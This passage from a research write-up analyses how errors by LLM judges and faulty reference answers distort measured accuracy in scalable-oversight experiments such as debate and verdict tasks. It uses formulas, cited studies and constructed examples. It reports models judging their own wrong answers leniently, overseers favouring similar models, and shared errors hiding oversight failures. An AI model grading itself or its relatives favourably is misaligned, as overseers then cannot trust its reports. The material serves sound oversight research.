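The losses were larger on SciQ, a set of science questions, where GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset.

The last two columns show that judges handle the conflict differently. GPT-4o rejected 73% of the answers that repeated the false reference and 92% of the true ones. It usually accepted an answer only when both the reference and its own belief supported it. On SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B accepted 93% of the answers that repeated the false reference and 76% of the true ones, so support from either the reference or its own belief was usually enough. On questions with a wrong reference, a judge like GPT-4o has low Se and high Sp,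 and one like this Qwen model has higher Se and very low Sp.

Random replacements are often absurd, and few real references are wrong in that way, so the losses with plausible replacements are a better guide for experimenters. These losses are smaller. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's loss fell from 37.3 points with random replacements to 13.0 with plausible ones, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 33.4 to 3.5.

Lee and colleagues argue that more capable judges are no safer. Their results support this for larger models, but not for reasoning models. On NQ-Open with random replacements, Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points, while its reasoning version lost 7.2. Together with GPT-5's result, this suggests that overriding the reference is less of a problem with recent reasoning models.

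In these tests the judge's belief was right and the reference was wrong. An experimenter with good references worries about the opposite case, where a mistaken judge overrides a correct reference. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. The judges were almost equally accurate with either reference, so they apparently followed a reference that contradicted their own answer about as well as one that agreed with it.

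The paper presents this as evidence that judges are reliable when the reference matches their beliefs. It also suggests that mistaken beliefs seldom cause a judge to override a correct reference, perhaps because models hold mistaken beliefs less firmly. However, some of the conflicts were slight, such as "secularism" versus "separationism".

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge's beliefs matter most when it has no reliable reference. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, mostly about business and finance. Three annotators labelled each response as correct or incorrect. Dropping the responses without a clear label left 1,036 for testing judges on single answers.

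They also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself. The table gives each judge's agreement with the annotators (Cohen's kappa).

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
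| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed less with the annotators on questions the judges could not answer themselves. A human-written reference removed most of this disadvantage. Oversight experiments use hard questions, which a judge without a reference is likely to grade worst.

A reference the judge writes itself is a poor substitute. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, using its own reference raised agreement only from 0.21 to 0.24. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges did worse when they used their own wrong answer as a reference, because they could then penalize correct responses.

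When grading single responses, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached an overall kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.52, so a good reference helped more than a stronger judge. When picking the better of two responses, GPT-4o did better, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56. The first comparison is more relevant here because scoring an overseer's answer is more like grading a single response.

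The benefit of human references may be somewhat exaggerated. The annotators saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct even if they noticed a mistake. A judge with those references would agree with the annotators partly because both relied on the same text.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong references. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question and 0.21 with a wrong one. The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct responses, as in the physics study. Model-written references can also be wrong by accident. The researchers checked 40 GPT-4 references from MT-Bench, a popular benchmark for chat models, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

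### Which overseers lose and which gain

The effect on an overseer's measured accuracy depends on whether the reference or the judge is wrong. This table compares a judge that always follows the reference with one that always follows its own belief.

| Situation | Overseer's answer | Judge that follows the reference | Judge that follows its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference wrong, judge's belief right** | Correct | Scored incorrect | Scored correct |
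| **Reference wrong, judge's belief right** | Repeats the reference's mistake | Scored correct | Scored incorrect |
| **Reference right, judge's belief wrong** | Correct | Scored correct | Scored incorrect |
| **Reference right, judge's belief wrong** | Repeats the judge's mistake | Scored incorrect | Scored correct |

Anchoring is especially unfair to a protocol that works well. If a debate helps overseers answer a question correctly when the reference is wrong, the judge marks their correct answer wrong. Overriding can instead reward a common misconception. If the overseer and the judge both hold it, the judge marks the overseer's wrong answer correct, even though the reference is right.

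In a verdict task, the same mistakes reverse the overseer's score, as the faulty BigCodeBench tests did. If a wrong reference makes the judge reject an AI's correct answer, an overseer who also rejects it gets credit.

Whether a judge does less harm by following the reference or its own belief depends on how often each is right. Suppose, for example, that 5% of references are wrong, the judge's belief is wrong on 20% of questions, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, only the reference is right on 190 and only the judge is right on 40, so following the reference is clearly better.

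If 25% of references are wrong, roughly the rate in HLE, and the judge is wrong on only 10% of questions, then with independent errors, 1,000 questions would include 75 where only the judge is wrong and 225 where only the reference is wrong. A conflict would then more often mean that the reference is wrong. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because hard questions cause trouble for both experts and models.

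### Can one prompt prevent both?

Rewording the judge's instructions probably can't prevent both overriding and anchoring. An instruction to follow the reference reduces overriding but makes anchoring worse, and an instruction to correct bad references does the reverse. To avoid both errors, the judge would need a way to determine whether its own belief or the reference is correct, and rewording doesn't provide one.

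Lee and colleagues tried four remedies for overriding with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost when the reference changed.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| **Use only the reference** | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| **Examples with swapped references** | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
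| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| **Majority vote over reasoned verdicts** | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

None of them solved the problem. The direct instruction helped a little in every column. Reasoning helped with plausible replacements but increased the losses with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge.

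Even explicitly telling a judge that the reference is correct does not always make the judge follow it. The prompt used by Krumdick and colleagues included this statement, but GPT-4o still sometimes overruled wrong references. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted a correct response, which was the right result but went against its instructions.

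Prompts that let the judge use its own knowledge do not reliably prevent anchoring either. The physics prompt allowed credit for correct alternative methods, but the models still rejected many correct answers. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step cut its error with false solutions from 36.9% to 25.3%. But DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons before every answer, had an error of 39.1% without that instruction.

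Warning a model that the reference may be wrong can also reduce its accuracy. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 158 problems. They averaged 28% accuracy unaided and 85% when the prompt contained the correct answer. Accuracy fell when the prompt also warned that this answer might be wrong, and usually fell further when it said that the answer was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 51% after the stronger warning, compared with 23% unaided, so the warning weakened the answer's influence without eliminating it. These models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a similar warning could lead a judge to distrust good references.

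Wu and colleagues told their own judge not to question the reference. Without that instruction, it criticized the problem instead of grading the response.

It is better to check the references separately from judging whether answers match them. Before scoring, a strong model can answer every question without seeing the references or the overseers' answers. An expert then examines each question where the model's answer conflicts with the reference, and corrects the reference if necessary. During scoring, the equivalence judge only has to decide whether an answer matches the reference. This treats all protocols alike, because every answer to a question is compared with the same reference. The check will miss mistakes that the reference and the model share.

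The FactForm grader of Feng and colleagues combines the two jobs with more control than a single general instruction allows. The model fills in a form with separate entries for whether the answer matches the reference and whether retrieved evidence supports it, and a program calculates the score. The search uses only the question, so an overseer's answer cannot influence which evidence it finds. The model's own knowledge mainly counts when an answer differs from the reference and the evidence is inconclusive. This protects correct answers from a wrong reference, but an answer that repeats the reference's mistake can still pass because FactForm accepts answers that match the reference.

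### Running a swapped-reference test before scoring

An experimenter can use the method of Lee and colleagues to test whether a judge follows its references. The test needs perhaps 200 questions from the experiment, each with an expert-checked reference. For each question, the experimenter writes a plausible wrong answer and confirms that it is wrong. In a debate experiment, the dishonest debater's answer is a natural choice.

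The experimenter then writes both answers in the overseers' style and runs the judge on all four combinations of reference and answer, using the prompt and settings planned for the experiment. With 200 questions, a result of 95% for one combination has a margin of error of about three points.

The four results should be reported separately, because an average can hide large differences. GPT-4o's 59% on the replaced NQ-Open references was an average of 92% and 27%. If the judge often rejects answers that repeat a swapped reference, it may also reject correct answers it believes are wrong. If it often accepts true answers that contradict a swapped reference, it may also accept misconceptions it believes.

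A further check tests whether the judge follows the reference when its own belief is wrong. The judge first answers the same questions without a reference, and the experimenter keeps the ones it gets wrong. When the judge then grades answers to those questions with the correct reference in the prompt, it should accept the correct answer and reject its own earlier one. There may be few such questions, so this check may need a larger sample.

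A script that compares strings passes the swapped-reference test easily if it can parse the answers, because it has no beliefs about the question. It would also reproduce every mistake in the references, and so would a language model that scored perfectly on the test. The better a judge does on this test, the more the experiment depends on having correct references.

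## What judge errors do to measured accuracy

The size and direction of the error in measured accuracy depend on how many answers are correct and on whether the judge scores every protocol the same way. A judge that rejects one correct answer in ten, for example, does not lower every result by a tenth. In verdict tasks, judge errors that are too rare to matter when a weak model writes the answers can largely determine the result when a strong model writes them.

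### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

In an answer task, an overseer with true accuracy θ gets credit for correct answers that the scoring accepts, a share Se × θ of all answers. The overseer also gets credit for incorrect answers that it accepts, a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ). Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ) = (1 − Sp) + J × θ

Measured accuracy therefore rises linearly with true accuracy, with a slope equal to the acceptance gap J. In a constructed example with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95, an overseer who is right 50% of the time scores 47.5%, and one who is right 60% of the time scores 56%. The true gain of 10 points shrinks to 8.5 because J is 0.85.

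A smaller gain is also harder to tell from chance. When accuracy is near 50%, the number of questions an experiment needs grows roughly as 1/J². That means about 38% more questions at J = 0.85 than with perfect scoring, and four times as many at J = 0.5.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the score overstates accuracy when θ is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and understates it when θ is above that threshold. The threshold is 33% in the example above and 75% when Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7.

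At the threshold, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel, so a judge can get the total right while misjudging many answers. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, scored GPT-5's answers to 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Their totals nearly matched, but they disagreed on 338 answers. Mathematicians examined 100 of these and set aside 14 where the dataset was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Since the totals nearly matched, it must have wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

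The next table applies the formula to five graders that Feng and colleagues tested on general-knowledge answers from EVOUNA. Their human labels record whether an answer is factually correct, so the rates include both judge errors and reference errors. For BEM and FactForm, which give scores between 0 and 1, the formula gives the average score.

| Grader | Average credit, correct answers | Average credit, incorrect answers | Measured when θ = 50% | Measured when θ = 60% |
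|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | 0.179 | 0.010 | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| **Contains a reference** | 0.716 | 0.058 | 38.7% | 45.3% |
| **BEM** | 0.847 | 0.395 | 62.1% | 66.6% |
| **Language model, yes or no** | 0.802 | 0.027 | 41.5% | 49.2% |
| **FactForm** | 0.918 | 0.073 | 49.6% | 58.0% |

Exact match would reduce a 10-point gain in accuracy to a measured gain of less than two points. BEM would overstate accuracy and still miss more than half of the gain.

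### How much is the judge's fault

Se combines two sources of error. Let *m* be the share of correct answers that mean the same as the reference. Suppose the judge accepts a share *a* of answers that match the reference and a share *b* of those that don't. Then

Se = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

If *w* is the share of incorrect answers that repeat a mistake in the reference, then similarly

1 − Sp = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

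Setting *m* = 0.92, *w* = 0.01, *a* = 0.975 and *b* = 0.04 gives the rates in the first example, Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95. In this constructed case, a perfect judge with the same references would raise J from 0.85 to 0.91, while perfect references with the same judge would raise it to 0.935. An experimenter who knew only that Se was 0.90 might spend the budget on a better judge, even though correcting the references would help more.

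### When PGR survives

If Se and Sp are the same for the baseline, the protocol and the ceiling, scoring errors leave the performance gap recovered (PGR) unchanged. The term 1 − Sp disappears in each subtraction, and J cancels in the division:

measured PGR = J(θ_protocol − θ_baseline) / J(θ_ceiling − θ_baseline) = true PGR

PGR is then exactly right even with a poor judge, as long as J is not zero, although random error still grows as J shrinks. This is a good reason to report PGR alongside accuracy. But the cancellation fails when the rates differ, as these constructed cases show. Se is 0.90 and Sp is 0.95 unless the row gives other values.

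| | Baseline | Protocol | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True accuracy** | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.50 |
| **Same rates for all three** | 39% | 56% | 73% | 0.50 |
| **Ceiling copied from a published figure** | 39% | 56% | 80% | 0.41 |
| **Se = 0.80 for the baseline only** | 35% | 56% | 73% | 0.55 |
| **Se = 0.80 for the ceiling only** | 39% | 56% | 65% | 0.65 |

Bowman and colleagues could safely use published expert accuracy as the ceiling because their answers were multiple-choice letters. In a free-form version, using the published figure would be an easy mistake, because the experts' answers would need to go through the same judge as everyone else's.

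Se could plausibly also be low for the ceiling alone. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, and the ceiling in an oversight experiment is often a strong model working alone. A low Se makes the ceiling's measured accuracy too low, so the protocol appears to close more of the gap than it does.

A protocol that doesn't improve true accuracy can still have a positive measured PGR. Suppose true accuracy stays at 40%, but the judge's Se is 0.90 on the protocol's answers and 0.80 on the baseline's. The protocol will seem to recover about 11% of the gap.

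### A gain that does not exist

Unequal error rates distort a direct comparison between protocols more than equal ones do. Suppose overseers are truly right 55% of the time under each of two protocols, and Sp is 0.95 for both. Under the first, people type terse answers and Se is 0.85. Under the second, an AI assistant helps word the answers and Se is 0.97. Measured accuracy is 49.0% under the first protocol and 55.6% under the second, so the second seems 6.6 points better.

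For any two protocols A and B, the measured difference is

J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + (Se_B − Se_A)θ_B + (Sp_A − Sp_B)(1 − θ_B)

The first term is the true difference, shrunk as before. The other two come only from the scoring, and they can outweigh the first. If the terse protocol's true accuracy were 60% instead of 55%, its measured accuracy would be 53.0%, still lower than the polished protocol's.

Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because the false gain stays the same while the margin of error shrinks. With 2,000 answers per protocol, a false gain of 6.6 points is more than four standard errors. Chernyshev and colleagues also point out that more data cannot overcome systematic errors by judges of mathematics.

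Real judges can also reverse the order of two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind Qwen, and another put it 11.5 points behind. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

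In mathematics the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and each judge's J was similar for both. But the gaps measured with the judges were 4.6 and 3.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. J was between 0.09 and 0.67 throughout the study, well below that of the best judges with a reference, so a reversal as large as the one in biology is unlikely with a good judge. The mathematics result is the more useful warning, because a difference in error rates too small to show up clearly in a check of the judge was enough to make a near-tie look like a real difference.

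Error rates can also differ between conditions of a single experiment. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares an automatic scorer with a language-model rater on 288 responses from six conditions. The scorer's precision ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across conditions. If each condition supplied 48 responses, the published counts imply that the scorer accepted 7 of the 21 responses the rater rejected in one condition and 1 of 20 in another. These counts are small, and the rater, itself a model, may also have made errors.

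### Why error rates differ between protocols

Answer length is the most obvious cause. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, R2-D2 scored 40 points higher than InstructGPT under exact match, although the two were equally accurate. If exact match accepted no wrong answers, its Se was 0.18 for InstructGPT's full sentences and 0.74 for R2-D2's short phrases.

The effect of output length on language-model judges is harder to predict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the outputs in six datasets by length and tested four judges without giving them reference answers. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the datasets, but no pattern held across all six.

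Judge accuracy also depends on whether a person or a model wrote the answer. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 solutions by high-school students and 224 model-written solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark exactly on 67.6% of the model-written solutions but only 37.7% of the students'. All four judges did worse on the students' work, though for DeepSeek-V3.2 the difference in serious errors was small. Rewriting the surface style did not close the gap.

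These judges graded whole derivations, which is harder than comparing final answers, but the direction of their errors is still relevant. Many of Gemini's serious errors were too generous, such as giving partial credit after a calculation mistake or being lenient about gaps in the logic. The constructed example above assumed that the judge marks terse human answers too harshly, but a judge that reads people's working could just as well favour them.

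Hedging can affect both rates. If debate leaves 20% of overseers listing both debaters' answers, and the judge accepts half of these in violation of the matching rule, debate's measured accuracy will be 10 points too high. If the judge may decline to decide, measured accuracy can instead be too low. Feng and colleagues found that 79 to 89% of the answers their graders marked "cannot judge" were correct. If experimenters count such answers as incorrect, a protocol that produces awkwardly worded answers more often will have a lower Se.

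Protocols can also differ in which questions they help with. In another constructed example, overseers working alone answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, all of them easy, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers to easy questions. Debate adds 10 correct answers to hard questions, but the judge accepts only 60% of correct answers to those because of complicated notation or faulty references. If Sp is 0.95 throughout, measured accuracy rises from 50% to 55.5%. It would have risen to 59% if the new answers had been as easy to score as the old ones. The experiment therefore understates the gain from debate, even though the judge treats each answer the same way whichever protocol produced it.

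Ballon and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real risk. On the hardest quarter of their difficulty scale, replacing GPT-5 mini with Omni-Judge as the judge lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 12.0 points and raised Kimi K2 Thinking's by 3.9. On the easiest quarter, it lowered their scores by 3.3 and 1.5 points, respectively.

Asking every overseer for only a final answer in the same format removes most differences in length and style, but overseers may still differ in which questions they get right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups of responses that differ in features such as length. Grouping responses by question difficulty is also sensible.

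Some experiments also ask overseers how confident they are and compute a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one. If an overseer gives a correct answer with 95% confidence, a false mismatch raises the penalty from 0.0025 to 0.9025, whereas at 60% confidence the penalty rises from 0.16 to 0.36. False mismatches therefore worsen the score most for protocols that make overseers rightly confident. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues compared recalibrated confidence with the models' original stated confidence. Recalibration looked better by 0.239 under exact match but was worse by 0.103 under human labels.

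### Why a perfect overseer looks worse as the model improves

In a verdict task, scoring errors corrupt the labels against which experimenters check the overseer. Consider an overseer who never makes a mistake, and let *c* be the share of the AI's answers that are truly correct. The answers labelled wrong include truly wrong ones, a share Sp × (1 − *c*) of the total, and mislabelled correct ones, a share (1 − Se) × *c*. The perfect overseer rejects only the truly wrong ones, so the apparent rejection rate is

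Sp(1 − *c*) / [Sp(1 − *c*) + (1 − Se)*c*]

The next table shows a constructed case with 1,000 answers, Se = 0.95 and Sp = 1. The last column gives macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues used.

| Truly correct | Truly wrong | Correct but labelled wrong | Apparent rejection rate | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 500 | 25 | 95% | 97.5% | 0.97 |
| **90%** | 100 | 45 | 69% | 95.5% | 0.90 |
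| **98%** | 20 | 49 | 29% | 95.1% | 0.71 |

The overseer is perfect and the scoring is equally good in every row. The apparent rejection rate still falls sharply, because a better model makes fewer real errors while the number of mislabelled correct answers rises slightly. An experimenter could easily mistake this for oversight getting worse as models improve.

Plain accuracy hardly changes, but in the last row an overseer who accepted every answer would be right 98% of the time. Macro-F1 deals with that problem by giving more weight to the rare wrong answers, but their labels are the least reliable. No choice of measure therefore makes up for bad labels when almost all of a model's answers are correct.

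Label errors on this scale are common in benchmarks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on most of the benchmarks it examines, more than half of model failures can be attributed to label noise. Some of the remaining failures were real, so dismissing all of a strong model's recorded errors would also be a mistake.

### Could label errors explain a published result?

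The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites a finding from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) that a judge without a reference caught far fewer wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. In that study, 15 models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions. The judging models were overseers in a verdict task, since they had to say whether each solution was correct without seeing a reference. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

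Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of error each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while strong models make mistakes inside coherent arguments. This is plausible, but mislabelled answers would also produce a fall.

The mathematics labels came from Math-Verify. When it could not parse an answer or marked it incorrect, Zhou and colleagues rechecked the answer with other string-matching programs and with two language models that saw the reference. The rechecks probably corrected many false mismatches, but they could not detect a wrong reference. One of the two models, Qwen2.5-72B, was both overseer and part of the judge.

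How much label error would it take to produce the fall? Let λ be the share of answers labelled wrong that are truly correct. If the overseer rejects a share *r* of truly wrong answers and a share *e* of truly correct ones, and its errors are unrelated to the scoring's, then

apparent rejection rate = *r*(1 − λ) + *e*λ

Suppose the weak model's labels are perfect, so that *r* = 0.68, and that Qwen2.5-72B catches truly wrong answers from both models equally well. The paper's overseers accepted nearly all correct answers from strong models, so *e* = 0.05 is a reasonable guess. Label error alone would then explain the whole fall to 0.17 if λ were 0.81 for the strong model, and half of the fall if λ were 0.40.

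The next table converts these values into the share of the strong model's correct answers that the scoring would have to reject, assuming it accepts no wrong ones. That share depends on how many of the strong model's answers are truly correct.

| Part of the fall explained | 80% correct | 90% correct | 98% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 points** | 4.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| **Half (25.5 points)** | 17% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
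| **All (51 points)** | impossible | 47% | 8.7% |

Huang and colleagues' results show roughly which values are realistic. On average, Math-Verify accepted 92% of the correct answers from their stronger models. When other models reread the answers it had rejected, the best general-purpose model recovered 59% of the correct ones, and the best specially trained model recovered 86%. If the rechecks by Zhou and colleagues did about as well, their scoring still rejected 1 to 3% of correct answers. With 90% of answers correct, these rejections would account for about 6 to 14 of the 51 points.

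Wrong references could add to this because of how Zhou and colleagues chose the problems. To compare models on equal terms, they measured rejection only on problems where every model had given at least one answer labelled wrong, and drew one such answer per model at a time. As with HLE's selection rule, a problem with a wrong reference will almost always pass this filter. On such a problem, most of a strong model's "wrong" answers may be right, while a weak model's are more often really wrong. For example, if 70 of the 2,347 mathematics problems had wrong references and 300 problems passed the filter, up to 23% of the strong model's "wrong" answers could be correct, which would account for up to 15 points. The 70 and 300 are invented, and none of these calculations shows that the labels were wrong.

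Some of the paper's supporting evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Zhou and colleagues had a language model check 98,782 responses labelled wrong for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers, and found fewer of these faults in responses from stronger models. But a correct answer mislabelled as wrong would usually have none of these faults. The fall also persisted with different prompts and a much larger overseer, but these checks left the labelling method unchanged.

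The multiple-choice results are better evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Overseers also rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger models on knowledge and language-reasoning questions, where the answers are mostly option letters and false mismatches should be rare. In mathematics, the rejection rate fell less for overseers that reasoned at length before their verdict. This limits how many labels can be wrong, because even a perfect overseer would reject only a share 1 − λ of the answers labelled wrong. The effect is probably real, but the drop from 68% to 17% may well exaggerate its size.

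## Errors the judge shares with AI overseers

Most of the calculations so far assume that the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to mistakes in the scoring. That assumption is reasonable when the overseer is a person and a script does the scoring, but it is much less safe when the overseer and the equivalence judge are both language models, because developers train such models on similar text, with similar methods, and sometimes on each other's output.

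Suppose an AI answers "reticular formation" to the question about the nerve palsy, and the reference is "midbrain", which is correct. An AI overseer with the same misconception accepts the answer. If the judge shares the misconception and overrides the reference, it accepts the answer too. The experiment then counts the overseer's verdict as correct, although both the overseer and the judge are wrong.

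### When shared errors raise the score

In a verdict task, let α be the overseer's accuracy and λ the accuracy of the labels that the scoring supplies. Let *c* be the covariance of the two being right, which is how much more often both are right than independence would predict. (The last section used λ and *c* for other quantities.) Both are then right on a share αλ + *c* of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − α)(1 − λ) + *c*. With only two options, a wrong verdict and a wrong label always agree. The measured accuracy is therefore

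agreement = αλ + (1 − α)(1 − λ) + 2*c*

In this constructed example, α is 0.80 and λ is 0.90 in every row.

| Label errors that the overseer also makes | *c* | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| **20% (independent errors)** | 0 | 0.74 |
| **Half** | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| **All** | 0.08 | 0.90 |

If *q* is the share of label errors that the overseer also makes, the formula simplifies to

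measured accuracy = α + (2*q* − 1)(1 − λ)

Measured accuracy is too high when *q* is above one half and too low when it is below. With independent errors, *q* equals 1 − α, which is less than one half for any overseer that does better than chance, so independent errors usually lower measured accuracy. The formula also implies that measured accuracy can't be wrong by more than 1 − λ. Labels that are 98% accurate can therefore shift it by at most two percentage points, however strongly the errors correlate.

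Hard questions alone are unlikely to raise measured accuracy above true accuracy. Suppose the overseer is right on 95% of an easy half and 65% of a hard half, while the labels are right on 98% and 82%. If the errors are otherwise independent, *c* is 0.012 and measured accuracy is 0.764, below the true accuracy of 0.80. Measured accuracy is too high only if the overseer is wrong on more than half of the mislabelled items, which usually requires a common misconception or an answer that misleads both models.

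Shared errors can also reverse a comparison. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct, and an AI overseer working alone is right 75% of the time and repeats 80% of the label errors. Debate raises its accuracy to 80% and makes it rely less on its own beliefs, so it repeats only 30% of the label errors. Its measured accuracy then falls from 81% to 76%. A comparison between human and AI overseers can be reversed in the same way if humans share fewer errors with the judge.

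### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

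Having the same developer or architecture explains only part of this agreement. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement and a shared architecture added 7.6, after controlling for other features of the models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with the most accurate models.

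Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases their relatives most of all, and underrated more accurate ones. Let *s* be the share of joint errors on which the two wrong answers coincide. The measured accuracy of a model then exceeds its true accuracy by

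*s* × (share of questions both get wrong) − (share only the judge gets wrong)

A model stronger than the judge is right on many questions that the judge gets wrong, and it loses credit for each one. A weaker model loses less credit this way and gains credit whenever it repeats the judge's mistake. With *s* at 0.6, the weaker model's score is too high if it is also wrong on more than 62.5% of the questions that the judge gets wrong. Free-form answers can be wrong in more ways, so *s* is probably lower for them. Even so, when a strong model grades a weak overseer, this kind of error will probably inflate the overseer's score.

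The nine overseers in the study by Goel and colleagues, which judged free-form answers without a reference, show a related effect. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them. To measure resemblance, Goel and colleagues compare two models' agreement with what their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, they use the probability that each model assigns to each option. For free-form answers, they recommend using the share of questions on which the two models' answers match as the observed agreement. They recommend using the product of the two models' accuracies as the expected agreement, because independent wrong answers almost never match. For example, two models that are each right 60% of the time should agree on 36% of the questions. If the models agree on 55%, their similarity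 is about 0.30.

Overseers tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 across up to 39 answering models per overseer. Similar models also tend to be accurate, which explains some of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In a separate analysis of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers.

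This favouritism is a real failure of oversight, and correct scoring would show it. But if the judge also resembles the overseer, it will approve some of the same wrong answers and hide the failure. Goel and colleagues' check may have this problem, since its judges were also overseers. If so, the overseers accepted even more wrong answers than the check showed.

Models are especially lenient with their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without a reference answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checking model had written it, after allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. Hiding the wrong answers did not solve the problem, because models that answered the questions again without seeing them made the same error, or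 one compatible with it, 79% of the time.

### What changes when the judge has a reference

None of this evidence transfers directly to an equivalence judge. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and the models checking answers in the other two studies had no reference. A judge can distinguish "Sterling Holloway" from "Scarlett Johansson" without being able to answer who voiced the snake. If the reference is correct and the judge follows it, a misconception that the judge shares with the overseer does not affect the score. Krumdick and colleagues' results support this, since a human-written reference removed most of the judges' disadvantage on questions they could not answer themselves.

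The most direct test is in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Eight models answered about 4,200 questions on given passages, and seven judges, including four of those models, compared the answers with references. Ho and colleagues counted self-preference whenever a model accepted its own answer and the other six judges all rejected it. Among answers that exact match had rejected, this happened for 5.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 0.1 to 0.6% of those from the other three models that judged their own answers.

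This measure can be too high, because a generally lenient judge will accept answers that the others reject, whoever wrote them. It can also be too low, because it does not count mistakes common to several judges. The paper's published scores allow another check. On Quoref and DROP, the judge Llama 3.3 70B scored every system higher than the judge Qwen 2.5 72B did. If each judge favoured its own family, the difference should be largest for Llama answers and smallest for Qwen answers. Instead, it averaged 2.8 points for the Llama models and 4.3 points for the Qwen models. The order stays the same after allowing for answers that exact match had already accepted.

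A more recent example is *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam. Grok 4.3 graded the responses with a verified answer and a worked solution in its prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 2,634 of them. The two judges agreed on almost every response, and the study's main effect was the same size under either one. However, their agreement cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

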